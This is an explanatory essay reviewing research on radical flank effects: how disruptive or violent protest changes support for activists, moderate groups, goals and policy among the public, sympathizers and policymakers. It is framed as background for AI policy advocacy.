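# How radical protest affects the general public, sympathizers and policymakers differently, and what this means for AI policy

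## What is a radical flank effect, and whose reactions count?

A radical flank is the part of a social movement whose tactics or demands outsiders see as more extreme than those of the rest. The movement's other groups, which lobby, petition and march along agreed routes, are its moderate faction. Sociologists call it a radical flank effect when the radicals' actions change the moderates' support, money or influence. The effect is positive if the moderates gain and negative if they lose.

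It is harder to tell whether a protest has helped its cause than the definition suggests, because different audiences can react to it differently. A commuter stuck behind a road blockade may come to dislike the protesters. A sympathizer may join them or cancel a donation, and a minister may offer the movement's moderates a meeting. These differences matter for AI policy, where legislators and regulators write some of the rules and companies write others for themselves. A fall in public sympathy for protesters may or may not affect what those people decide.

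### Where the term comes from

In her 1975 book *The Politics of Women's Liberation*, the political scientist Jo Freeman used the term "radical flank" for the more revolutionary women's groups, which could make other feminists look respectable by comparison. In an article of the same year, Freeman (1975) described an American women's movement with two branches. The older branch was made up of national organizations with officers and bylaws, the most important being the National Organization for Women (NOW). The younger was a loose network of groups of five to thirty women, started by veterans of the civil rights and youth movements. People often called the older branch reformist and the younger one radical, but Freeman thought these labels were nearly useless. Some "reformist" groups had platforms that would have changed society beyond recognition, while the "radical" groups mostly did educational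 work.

The small groups also changed NOW. In 1969 and 1970 Betty Friedan, one of its founders, tried to drive lesbians out of the organization. By 1973, after three years of argument in the small groups and the feminist press, NOW had passed a resolution supporting laws against discrimination based on sexual orientation. So radicals can shift what moderates ask for, and a researcher who tracks only the moderates' popularity or income will miss this effect.

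The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" and made the first systematic study of it, in a 1984 article and then a book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970* (Haines, 1988). He argued that the appearance of radical alternatives drew white support toward the moderates. This contradicted the common belief that militant black groups had provoked a white backlash (a fall in support for the activists, the movement or its goal, caused by the action itself). Most of his evidence concerned outside donations, and *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) found large gaps in that evidence. Haines also pointed to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which Congress passed during a racial crisis and which granted things moderate organizations had long asked for. On this reading, officials chose moderate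 demands over radical ones. That is plausible, but timing alone cannot separate the radicals' pressure from that of the very large moderate movement around them.

Haines stressed that "radical" is a relative term. Outsiders had once applied it to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, which was considered moderate by the 1960s. A later encyclopedia entry, *Radical Flank Effects* (Haines, 2013), tied the label to how legitimate the relevant outside audiences find a group's objectives, rhetoric and tactics. A group can therefore be radical to one audience and moderate to another. For example, a committee of specialists may consider a demand extreme even if most voters see it as common sense.

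### Radical tactics and radical demands

A group can be radical in its demands, its tactics, or both. For example, one campaigner might mail a polite petition for a permanent worldwide halt to AI development, while another might chain herself to a company's doors to demand that it publish a safety report. *When Are Social Protests Effective?*, a research review by Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues (2024), includes both in its definition of a radical flank, along with beliefs, choice of words and openness to compromise.

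Elsewhere in the same review, though, they use the term much more narrowly, to mean a smaller violent group alongside a larger nonviolent one. Their historical example is the Black Panthers beside the wider civil rights movement. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) likewise studied armed groups that operated at the same time as mass nonviolent campaigns. A claim that radical flanks work is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the flank did, because results about armed groups are a poor guide to the effects of a sit-in in a lobby.

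In their review, Shuman and colleagues classify tactics by whether they break society's norms for expressing disagreement and whether they directly harm people or property. Marches, rallies and petitions do neither. Strikes, sit-ins and road blockades break norms, and sometimes laws, without doing direct harm. The researchers call these "nonnormative nonviolent" protest; a plainer term is nonviolent disruption. Riots and property destruction count as violence.

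That last step includes both a smashed window and the 1992 Los Angeles riots, in which 63 people died. Property damage should be distinguished from attacks on people, because an audience may forgive one and not the other, and a study of "violent protest" may have shown its participants either. The boundaries between steps are also partly a matter of opinion. Shuman and colleagues acknowledge that people judge the same act differently depending on who is protesting and who is judging. Throwing soup at a famous painting, as the climate group Just Stop Oil did, is a borderline case.

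### The three audiences

The general public means people with no special commitment to the cause and no power over the decision beyond a vote. Sympathizers already share the movement's goal, whether or not they have acted on it. Policymaking elites make the decision or directly shape it. They include legislators, officials, regulators and their expert advisers, and company leaders when the rule at issue is a company's own.

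Protesters can gain and lose different things with each audience. With the public, they risk backlash but hope for a contrast effect, in which moderates seem more reasonable beside radicals. Psychologists have tested this effect in experiments. Sympathizers already agree with the goal, so the main question is mobilization, meaning whether they go on to join, donate or vote on the issue. For elites, the relevant outcome is policy responsiveness, which is any movement toward what the protesters ask, from granting a hearing to changing a rule. Elites may also react to an escalation threat, the expectation that refusing now will bring worse disruption later.

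Some sympathizers also make or influence policy. A legislator may have worried about AI for years, and a donor to the movement may have direct access to a minister. Freeman (1979), in *Model for Analyzing the Strategic Options of Social Movement Organizations*, used the term "conscience constituency" for sympathizers who give a movement resources without standing to benefit themselves. A foundation president can belong to this group and also sit on a government advisory board. If a blockade annoys her, the movement may lose both a grant and a supporter on the board.

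Chenoweth and Schock collect from earlier work several ways radicals might help moderates, and these also involve different audiences. Moderates may come to look less threatening to elites, or gain support from the public or outside parties. Radicals may also bring on a political crisis that ends in the moderates' favor. Street disruption is not always necessary. In *Are You One of Those Women?*, McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015) studied the campaign for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment in Texas and found that conflict between women's groups could itself contribute to a radical flank effect that benefited the activists.

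### Lipsky's argument about third parties

Most protesters have nothing to offer the people they protest against and little to threaten them with. Starting from that fact, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1968) asked in *Protest as a Political Resource* how groups with hardly any money, status or organization get anything from a city government. He found it hard to believe that fifteen people occupying a mayor's office could shift city policy by themselves, but they may be able to reach a wider public whose opinion the mayor cares about.

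In Lipsky's account, protesters want to bargain with someone, such as a mayor, but have nothing the mayor wants. They therefore stage something unusual enough for newspapers and television to cover. The coverage reaches the groups whose opinions matter to the mayor, which Lipsky called the mayor's reference publics. These might be voters in a close district or the civic associations that defend a department's budget. Their opinions give the protesters a bargaining resource, because the mayor responds if these groups react in a way that suits the protesters, or if the mayor merely expects them to.

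Lipsky distinguished this from a strike or an economic boycott, where the protesters hold something the target needs and can confront the target directly. He also distinguished it from building an alliance, where the newcomers want much the same thing as the protesters. The third parties he described may have quite different goals. They may simply hate to see people suffer, or want the disruption to stop. They can come from any of the three audiences.

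Working through other people is difficult because protest leaders have to satisfy their own members, the press, the third parties and the target all at once, and what pleases one group often offends another. Angry language can hold a group together and get it on the news, but it can also get its leaders excluded from officials' negotiations. Policy councils also expect legal expertise, reliable data and a reputation for objectivity, which groups whose main skill is staging dramatic protests seldom have.

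Officials can calm their reference publics while giving the protesters very little. Lipsky listed six ways to do it. A city can hold a ceremony, fix the few worst cases that reporters have found, or reorganize to handle such cases faster. It can also claim it lacks the money, discredit the protest's leaders, or commission a study that will report after the group has fallen apart. Lipsky called gestures of reassurance symbolic rewards and contrasted them with material ones, such as repaired housing. The distinction matters for anyone who counts official statements as victories for a protest movement.

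Lipsky based this argument on field observation in several American cities and in Mississippi, and on written accounts of other protests, but ran no statistical test. Freeman later extended it to include what she called bystander publics, people who are not the target of an action but can affect its outcome. Movements try to win them over, or at least to keep them from urging the target to stand firm. In her example, organizers in the southern civil rights movement used nonviolent demonstrations, expecting that a violent response would bring support from outside. When they took the same tactics north, the people who had been bystanders became the target, and the tactics largely failed.

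### Which action, which audience, which outcome

By the 2020s, research on protest had produced seemingly contradictory results. In many studies peaceful protest worked best, in others disruption did, and in a few even riots seemed to. Shuman and colleagues ask which type of action, audience and outcome each study examined, and argue that much of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different things in different people.

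Sorted this way, the studies show that peaceful protest within accepted norms does best at mobilizing sympathizers, while disruptive protest does better at winning support for policy concessions among people who resist the change. Shuman and colleagues explain this by what each audience wants. Sympathizers join when they can identify with the protesters and when joining is easy and safe. Resistant people will not join in any case and would find it easiest to ignore the protest. Disruption makes it harder to ignore, so they may back a concession to end it, provided the protesters seem likely to stop once they get one.

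In their review, Shuman and colleagues divide members of the public, not officials, into sympathetic and resistant, although they mention governments as possible audiences. Researchers usually classify people by ideology, group loyalty or earlier attitudes. A conservative voter who warms to police reform after a protest is therefore evidence of a change in public opinion, not of a concession by policymakers. Shuman and colleagues also count both public support for a policy and its adoption as "policy change", and they warn that a result for one may not carry over to the other. Few of the studies they reviewed measured both mobilization and policy change, and most come from Western democracies. They present the pattern as a set of hypotheses to be tested.

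### Four outcomes that come apart

Support for the radicals, support for the moderates, support for the goal and policy change are four separate outcomes, and any of them can rise while another falls. In the earlier example, suppose the people in the mayor's office want the city to make landlords repair broken heating. The figures below are invented.

| Outcome | Before the occupation | After it |
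|---|---|---|
| Residents who approve of the occupiers | 35% | 20% |
| Residents who approve of the old tenants' association | 50% | 55% |
| Residents who want a heating rule | 60% | 60% |
| The rule itself | Stuck in committee | Passed |

Residents thought the occupation was rude. The tenants' association, which had asked for the same rule for years, looked sensible next to it. Nobody changed their mind about heating. But the local news showed cold apartments every night for a week, business leaders close to the mayor complained about the publicity, and the mayor made a deal with the association.

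Researchers would find a backlash if they polled residents about the occupiers, no effect if they polled them about heating, and a success if they read the council's minutes. All three findings would be correct, because each researcher would have measured something different.

All four figures are rarely available for real cases. Shuman and colleagues describe a study of the civil rights sit-ins that sorted southern counties by how heavily they had voted for segregationist policies. Sit-ins had the least effect where that vote was extremely high, but they still changed policy in places where about 58% had voted for segregation. The study did not measure individual residents' views, so it cannot show whether segregationists became less opposed to desegregation or whether the people in charge made concessions while most of their neighbors still disapproved.

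## What does a radical action do to opinion among the general public?

Experiments consistently show that most people think less of activists who block roads or damage property. Researchers still disagree about the other effects. The dislike may spread to the activists' goal and to moderate groups in the same movement, or the moderates may gain because they look reasonable by comparison.

### How backlash works

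The standard account comes from *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), which found that movements won less support when they used more extreme protest, meaning protest that people would see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. This held in all six of the paper's experiments, in which participants learned about a protest and then rated the movement behind it. The causes included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site.

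Suppose a woman reads that environmental activists have blocked a highway. She thinks it is wrong to trap innocent drivers. That judgment makes it harder for her to feel for the activists, and she stops seeing them as people like herself, which psychologists call a loss of identification. She then supports the movement less.

In the last three experiments, participants' answers fitted this sequence, but the sequence is less certain than the fall in support. Researchers can randomly assign people to read about a blockade but not to feel kinship with the protesters, so some participants may have felt distant from the activists because they had already stopped supporting them.

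Radical actions reduced support even among people who shared the protesters' politics. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Willer is a professor, conservatives' support for the anti-abortion movement fell after they read about activists blocking the entrance to a clinic. Liberals likewise turned against anti-Trump demonstrators who had caused a traffic jam by stopping cars taking his supporters to a campaign event. Activists do not seem to expect this. The researchers also surveyed 121 activists, and all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, which they believed would make their causes more popular.

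If backlash starts with a moral judgment, it should depend on whom the protest targets. *The Target of a Protest* tested this by showing 367 people in the UK a mock BBC article about a climate protest, aimed either at a fossil fuel corporation and its staff or at a shopping center and the general public. When the protest targeted shoppers, readers judged it more immoral and supported the movement less. Extreme tactics also worsened their moral judgment of the protest more when it targeted shoppers than when it targeted the corporation.

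Jarren Nylund and colleagues found no such difference in two experiments described in Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). The participants, 178 Australian psychology students and a politically representative sample of 511 people in the UK, each read about a protest outside either a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a shop or shopping center. The protest was either a peaceful rally with placards or a blockade with spray paint. Activists received less support when they blockaded than when they rallied, whichever target they chose. Nylund suggests that participants may have seen the company's employees as ordinary people, no more to blame than shoppers.

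### Does the goal lose support too?

In five of the six experiments by Feinberg and colleagues, participants who read about extreme protest also supported the movement's central cause less. According to Stanford's account, however, one extreme action is unlikely to change opinion on a cause that people have long debated in moral terms. If that is right, a badly received protest could reduce support more for a newer issue, on which many people have yet to form a view.

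A much larger experiment also found that radical protest reduced support for the protesters' goals. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested how a representative sample of 8,001 French people reacted to four kinds of protest: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transportation, and damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control condition, the extreme protests lowered support for the activist group, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger drops for more extreme protests.

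Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, found that reading about a disruptive climate protest lowered support for the action in Germany, but not for the protesters' demands. In June 2023, 1,698 people read one of three versions of an invented newspaper report about a protest near the Ministry of Transport in Berlin. The protesters either demonstrated in a park beside the ministry, blocked the street, or blocked the street and were confronted by a driver who tried to pull one of them away. On a scale from 1 to 11, average support for the action was 8.0 for the park, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with the driver. Support for the demands was about the same in all three groups.

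The driver's aggression made no significant difference to sympathy for the protesters. Joly and colleagues had expected it to increase sympathy, as violence against peaceful civil rights marchers had done in the United States. Their test was weak, however, because for ethical reasons they could not show participants anything very violent.

The sample, recruited through social media and an email list, was two-thirds male and leaned left. The results were similar among right-wing voters and regular car users, so this skew is less worrying. A bigger problem is that Germans had already seen a lot of Last Generation, a climate group whose members glued themselves to roads, so an invented news story may have had little effect on the opinions they already held. Of those who read about the park demonstration, 23% later wrongly remembered that the protesters had blocked a street.

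The French and German results are both consistent with a small but real loss of support for climate policies, so they conflict less than they seem to. A survey of 8,001 people can detect a shift in policy support that would be too small to detect among 1,698.

"The goal" can also mean several things, such as raising concern about a problem or winning support for a particular remedy. In the British experiment by Nylund and colleagues, the extreme protests increased people's concern about climate change and their intention to do something about it. But Clara Vandeweerdt's research, described by the University of Copenhagen (2025), shows that concern and support for a remedy can move in opposite directions. People who saw media coverage of disruptive protests generally ranked climate change as a more important issue. Yet when activists blocked a road to protest against new motorways in Denmark,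 those who saw the protest became more likely to support the motorways.

Opinion polls often ask people directly whether protest has put them off. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46% of respondents said that tactics such as stopping traffic or gluing oneself to a painting reduced their support for efforts to address climate change, while only 13% said the tactics increased it. But in an experiment by the same researchers, reminding people of these protests did not change their beliefs about climate change. This suggests that many of the 46% were reporting how annoyed they were with the protesters. It doesn't prove them wrong, because beliefs about whether humans are warming the planet are probably harder to shift than support for a tax.

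### A riot in the middle of a survey

In most of these experiments, people read a short description of a protest and answer questions right afterward. *If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd* (Muñoz and Anduiza, 2019) instead uses a face-to-face survey of 1,500 people in Barcelona that was under way when a real riot broke out. One question was whether respondents sympathized with 15M, the largely peaceful anti-austerity movement that had occupied Spain's city squares in 2011.

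On May 23, 2016, police evicted squatters from a former bank office in the Gràcia neighborhood, where a local 15M group had also met. Protests against the eviction turned into riots, with burning barricades, property destruction and dozens of injured protesters and police. Nobody planning the interviews could have foreseen the riots, so people interviewed before them should resemble those interviewed afterward, and on most characteristics they did.

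Before the riots, 65% of those who answered the question sympathized with 15M. Afterward 55% did. Once Muñoz and Anduiza had adjusted for small differences between the two groups, they put the drop at about 12 percentage points. They also split respondents by how they had voted in 2015:

| Past vote | Estimated change in support for 15M |
|---|---|
| Parties close to 15M | −6.8 points |
| Center-left parties | −15.5 points |
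| Center-right and right-wing parties | −13 points |
| Did not vote, or cast a blank ballot | −15.5 points |

The movement lost the least support among its firmest backers and the most among people it might have hoped to win over. The estimate for non-voters is uncertain because the sample included few of them.

The survey cannot separate the effect of the riots from that of the events around them. Barcelona residents also saw the eviction, police using batons and foam projectiles, and several politicians taking positions, mostly in support of the police. When Muñoz and Anduiza compared only people interviewed within two days before or after the riots began, they found no drop in support. When they widened the window to five days, they found a drop of 11 points. That delay suggests news coverage and political argument contributed to the drop, although the two-day comparison includes fewer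 than a hundred people. Support had not recovered by the time the interviews ended on June 9.

This is a negative radical flank effect on a whole movement, as Muñoz and Anduiza had predicted. Moderates gain from the comparison with radicals only if people can tell the two apart, and Muñoz and Anduiza doubted that the average citizen knows a movement well enough to do so. Their question did not test that doubt, because it named only "15M". Respondents who were disgusted by the rioters but still admired the peaceful majority could not say so. The question also did not cover the movement's economic demands, which people may have still supported.

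### The contrast effect

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested whether moderates can benefit from the backlash, which two of them had documented earlier. Their paper, *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

In one experiment, 1,116 people read about two animal rights groups, one after the other. The researchers varied the first group's goal and tactics. It wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all human use of animals. It either held marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic and company offices, poured blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which held demonstrations with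 singing, chanting and speeches.

People who had read about the blood and entrails supported the peaceful singers slightly more, averaging 5.25 on a seven-point scale, against 5.01 among people who had read about marches and teach-ins. The other experiment, with 1,656 people and two climate groups, gave a similar result. Its radical group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderate group was 73 out of 100 when it was paired with these radicals and 69 when it was paired with a peaceful group. Participants' stated willingness to sign the moderates' petition or attend their event was also higher when the other group was radical, at 53 compared with 49.

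Simpson and colleagues explain this as a contrast effect. After reading about stone-throwing, people rated the moderates' tactics as less radical, although the description of those tactics had not changed. They then identified with the moderates more and gave them more support. This sequence is the reverse of the one for backlash, and the researchers acknowledge the same uncertainty about the order of the steps. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly. Support for wider goals, such as eating less meat or passing climate policies, did not fall.

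The moderates' gain is small, at about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and psychologists usually call anything near 0.2 a small effect. The radicals lost much more than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, about four times the moderates' gain. A movement benefits overall only if the moderates' reputation matters much more than the radicals', perhaps because the moderates do the negotiating.

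#### Tactics or demands?

The researchers varied tactics and demands separately, so they could see which produced the contrast. Radical demands lowered support for the animal rights group that made them from 4.46 to 2.53, a larger drop than radical tactics caused. But they had no measurable effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders give more weight to what a group has done than to its mission statement, which it can word to suit its audience.

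The comparison between tactics and demands was somewhat uneven, because the tactics differed more than the demands did. In the climate experiment, participants rated the radical tactics 46 points more radical than the moderate ones on a 100-point scale, but the two sets of demands were only 26 points apart. The radical demand was an end to all fossil fuel use within a year. A demand that shocked people as much as stone-throwing might also produce a contrast.

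In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 4.90 to 5.32 when the radicals' demands were modest, but only from 5.12 to 5.17 when their demands were extreme. The difference between these two increases fell just short of statistical significance, and a similar difference in the climate experiment fell well short. If the difference is real, moderates benefit more from radical tactics when the radicals' demands are close to their own.

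#### Why the experiments may flatter moderates

Participants read clear descriptions of the moderate and radical groups within minutes of each other, which Simpson and colleagues point out makes the groups easier to contrast. With more time between the descriptions, people might confuse the groups and hold the radicals' actions against the moderates. The climate experiment provided some evidence of this. Radical tactics made participants think other people would approve of the moderates, which increased support for the moderates. When the researchers statistically controlled for this effect, radical tactics reduced that support.

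Every participant also read about two groups, never about the moderates alone. The experiments therefore show that moderates do better beside radicals than beside other moderates, but not whether they do better than they would if there were no radicals. A movement would want to know that when deciding whether to tolerate a radical wing.

Outside an experiment, a movement's opponents can try to persuade the public that its moderates and radicals are really one group. Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink or even reverse if opponents succeed, and to grow if the moderates publicly distance themselves from the radicals.

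### The M25 blockade

*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in a real campaign. In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil spent a working week climbing the gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and bringing traffic to a halt. The research group Social Change Lab had learned the dates in advance and commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 1,741 people on the Friday before. Of these, 1,415 answered again in the week or so after the campaign. The moderate group was Friends of the Earth, a much older environmental organization.

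Over those two weeks, the share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, but they were no more willing to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for it. Greater awareness was not associated with more support for climate policies either. The questionnaire, *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, covered three such policies: an end to exploration for new oil, an end to new licenses, and a state-funded home insulation program.

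The study had no control group of similar people whom the campaign did not reach. Such people would have been hard to find, since 92% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. People who have always cared about the environment will both know and like more groups, but because the study followed the same people over time, that long-standing interest cannot explain why their answers changed within two weeks.

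However, the annual United Nations climate summit, COP27, could also explain this result, since it ran from November 6 to 18, in the same fortnight. Someone who followed the summit on the news might have heard more about Just Stop Oil and also come to think better of Friends of the Earth, without the blockade having influenced their opinion. Social Change Lab replied that general interest in the climate should also have made such people more supportive of climate policies, and the data showed no such link. That is a good reply, but it doesn't fully rule out this explanation, because reading about the summit could improve a person's opinion of a familiar charity without changing their views on oil licenses.

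The measure of awareness is also doubtful. When a reader questioned the 92% figure, the research team replied that around 60% of respondents had claimed to know an organization the team had made up. The survey also described Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth side by side, so it may have created some of the contrast between them that it was meant to detect.

The same data are better evidence against a large backlash. Average support for climate policies rose from 4.28 to 4.49 on a seven-point scale during the fortnight, and the researchers attribute most of the rise to the summit. The blockade could have seriously reduced support only if coverage of the summit raised it by enough to offset the loss and still produce this increase. People who disliked Friends of the Earth from the start may have become less supportive of climate policies as they heard more about Just Stop Oil, while those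 who liked Friends of the Earth became more supportive. In the before-and-after comparison, that pattern was too weak to distinguish from chance.

Social Change Lab also polled the public during an earlier Just Stop Oil campaign, in April 2022, when larger groups blockaded oil depots and disrupted fewer ordinary people. Willingness to act did increase that time. The researchers guess that the public saw disrupting the oil industry as more legitimate than blocking a motorway. That explanation fits *The Target of a Protest* better than it fits Nylund's results.

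### When moderates gain nothing

The French experiment also tested whether learning about extreme protests made people more supportive of a more moderate climate group, and found no evidence of this contrast effect. A small sample is unlikely to be the reason. If the 8,001 participants were split evenly among a control condition and four protest conditions, each group would have had about 1,600 people, enough to detect an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues reported.

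In Germany, Joly and colleagues found that the blockade neither helped nor hurt Fridays for Future, the school-strike movement. It didn't change opinions of climate activists in general either. This is weaker evidence, because a study with three groups of under 600 people could easily miss such a small effect. The results also don't support the fear that radicals harm their moderate allies.

The contrast effect therefore occurs in some conditions, but it is small and did not appear in the largest test of it, so a moderate organization cannot count on becoming more popular whenever radicals block a road. The experiments that found the effect introduced people to two unfamiliar groups in quick succession and made the differences between them plain. French and American participants may also differ in how they regard protest, but the published results do not show which difference matters.

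### Black Lives Matter and conservatives in liberal areas

In the summer of 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, the United States saw one of the largest waves of protest in its history, most of it nonviolent. In *Protest movements involving limited violence can sometimes be effective*, Shuman, Hasan-Aslih and colleagues asked whether the violence that did occur had helped or hurt the movement's goals. They used records of protest events to compare the attitudes of people exposed to different kinds of protest.

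Conservatives living in liberal areas, whom one would expect to react badly, were more supportive of police reform where the protests had mixed nonviolence with some violence. According to a summary by the University of Groningen (2022), their prejudice against Black Americans did not diminish.

That combination fits the argument in Shuman's later review about resistant audiences. A conservative in a liberal city could find the protesters alarming and still decide that changing police rules was the quickest way to restore calm. But she would also have heard her neighbors, local newspapers and mayor arguing for reform all summer. The researchers could not randomly assign protests to cities, and places with mixed protests may already have differed from others. The finding also applies only to conservatives in liberal areas, so it gives no grounds for expecting violence to win over conservatives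 in conservative areas or the public as a whole.

### Which results conflict?

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the results measure different outcomes, which the table puts in separate columns. A dash means the results above do not cover that outcome.

| Study | Activists | Moderates or wider movement | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Fell | – | Fell in five of six experiments |
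| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Fell | No gain for moderates; less willingness to join the movement | Fell |
| Joly and colleagues | Fell | No change | No change |
| Nylund and colleagues, in Anthropocene | Fell | No fall | Concern rose |
| Muñoz and Anduiza | – | Fell | – |
| Simpson and colleagues | Fell | Small gain for moderates | No change |
| Ostarek and colleagues | – | Small gain for moderates | No link with awareness of the radicals |
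| Shuman and colleagues (2022) | – | – | Higher among conservatives in liberal areas |

The same event can have both the effect seen after the Barcelona riots and the seemingly opposite effect of the stone-throwing in Simpson's experiment, because people were rating different groups. People in Barcelona rated a movement that included the rioters, while Simpson's participants rated a named group that had not thrown any stones.

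The French experiment and Simpson's both tested online whether extreme tactics raise support for a separate moderate group, but they got different results. The French sample was larger and representative of the population. Ostarek's survey cannot settle the disagreement, because it had no control group and shows only that two changes were correlated. Simpson also co-authored the survey, so it is not an entirely independent check.

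The studies partly disagree about how radical action affects support for a movement's goal. Concern about climate change can rise while support for a tax falls, so Nylund's finding is compatible with the French one. It is harder to explain why Feinberg and colleagues usually found damage to the cause while Simpson, working with two of the same researchers and testing some very aggressive tactics, found none. One possible explanation is that Simpson's participants also read about a peaceful group, which may have reminded them that the cause had reasonable supporters. If so, moderates would reduce the damage that radicals do to support for the goal, and the damage would be worst for a movement that the public knows only through its most extreme members. This remains a guess, because the experiments were not designed to test it.

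Researchers also differ in what they compare a radical action with. Joly and colleagues describe two experiments. In an American one by Dylan Bugden, civil disobedience raised support for the climate movement compared with a control group, but only among Democrats and independents who accepted that humans cause climate change. In a German one by Daniel Saldivia Gonzatti and colleagues, road blockades lowered support for the protest compared with peaceful demonstrations. Both results can hold, because a blockade can help a movement more than no protest would but less than a peaceful march would.

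Researchers took almost all these measurements within minutes or weeks of a protest. Just Stop Oil and Last Generation protested for years, long enough for people to get used to them, grow to hate them, or forget which group had done what. Simpson and colleagues expect contrast to be strongest when people encounter the radicals and the moderates close together, so the small gain they found for moderates may be close to the most that moderates can expect.

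## How do people who already share the goal respond?

Activists often defend radical tactics by arguing that a movement can accept losing some public approval if its existing supporters are moved to act. To test this claim, researchers need to measure approval of the action, intention to act, and behavior separately. Suppose a man has worried about fracking for years but has never been to a protest. When activists wreck a drilling site, he might think they were wrong but still join a local campaign the following week because the news reminded him how much fracking worries him. Or he might approve of the sabotage and stay at home. Researchers can ask him in a survey whether he approves of the sabotage or would go to a protest, but they need records of attendance, donations or voting to find out what he did.

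### Why radical action might mobilize people, and why it might not

Research on why people join protests gives the claim some theoretical support. Ayanian and Tausch (2020) cite a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, that found three things each predicted whether people intended to act: a sense of injustice and the emotions that go with it, a belief that acting together works (efficacy), and identification with the movement or the group it defends. Becker and Tausch single out anger among the emotions.

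A radical action could strengthen several of these. A blockade might make a problem feel urgent, and news of the arrests might renew people's anger about it. An activist who goes to prison also shows sympathizers that someone else is willing to make a large sacrifice, which may make a donation or a Saturday march seem like the least they can do. If the target then concedes, sympathizers learn that action works.

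The evidence for these routes is uneven. Commons Library's *How Emotions Mobilise and Sustain the Anti-Coal Seam Gas Movement* describes a campaign against 850 proposed gas wells in New South Wales, Australia. Anger about the mining got people involved, and anger combined with the joy of connecting with their community kept them going. But the gas wells were enough to make them angry without a radical flank. The evidence for efficacy as a motive is weaker. Hornsey, Blackwood and colleagues, in *Why do people engage in collective action?*, note that research has found only limited support for the idea that people act because they expect their action to be effective.

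Radical action seems most likely to fail at making sympathizers identify with the protesters, since people identify more easily with peaceful ones. Shuman and colleagues add that friends are less likely to see someone who joins a peaceful protest as a radical. A sympathizer who reads about sabotage may feel ashamed of it, think it a stupid tactic, or worry that her employer will associate her with it. She could become both angrier about the problem and less attached to the protesters, so theory alone cannot predict what she will do.

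### Two experiments with peaceful and violent groups

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond when a movement contains both peaceful and violent groups. It measured support by asking whether participants would join a group's protests, give it money or share its posts, so the results show what participants said they would do.

In each of two experiments, participants read an invented newspaper article about a main group and a smaller "flank" group. Both groups were peaceful in one version, both were violent in another, and only the flank group was violent in a third. The peaceful main group was described the same way in the first and third versions, and the violent flank group the same way in the second and third, so any difference in support for either group between those versions had to come from the group it appeared beside.

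The first experiment involved 485 people in the UK and a campaign against a university's decision to serve less green food at its events. In the peaceful version of the main group, PlanetVeg, members held a peaceful demonstration and emailed staff and students. In the violent version of the flank group, SuperGreens, members harassed people who showed no interest in their petition, and a security guard was injured at their demonstration. Support for the peaceful PlanetVeg averaged 3.36 on a seven-point scale when SuperGreens was peaceful and 4.12 when it was violent, a gain of 0.50 standard deviations. This is more than three times the contrast effect that Simpson and colleagues found. Support for the violent SuperGreens averaged 1.86 when PlanetVeg was peaceful and 2.07 when PlanetVeg was also violent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

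In the second experiment, 455 Americans read about a campaign to ban fracking in Uintah County. The violent group rioted, vandalized the mayor's house and destroyed company property at a fracking site. This time the contrast mainly reduced support for the radicals, which was 2.70 beside another violent group and 1.91 beside a peaceful one. Support for the moderates was 3.83 beside radicals and 3.56 beside another peaceful group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Dasch and colleagues point out that the American article said the two groups had split over tactics, while the British one did not. They did not test whether this explained the different results in the two experiments.

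The British result may not be reliable either. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated two of the three versions with 127 Americans and found almost no gain for the moderates (0.03 standard deviations). A sample that size had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, but would probably miss a much smaller one.

#### How sympathizers differed

Dasch and colleagues could compare sympathizers with other people only in the American experiment, because just 6.8% of participants in the British one scored at or below the midpoint of the sympathy scale. The scale measured general environmental concern, for example by asking whether over-consumption threatens life on Earth. A sympathizer in this research is therefore someone who worries about the environment, but who may never have given money to a campaign and may not want to ban fracking.

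The table shows approximate levels of support in the American experiment, calculated from Dasch and colleagues' published regression results. "High" and "low" sympathy mean one standard deviation above and below the average.

| Group being rated | High sympathy | Low sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful main group, beside a peaceful group | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Peaceful main group, beside a violent group | 5.2 | 2.6 |
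| Peaceful flank group, beside a peaceful group | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Violent flank group, beside a violent group | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Violent flank group, beside a peaceful group | 2.6 | 1.4 |

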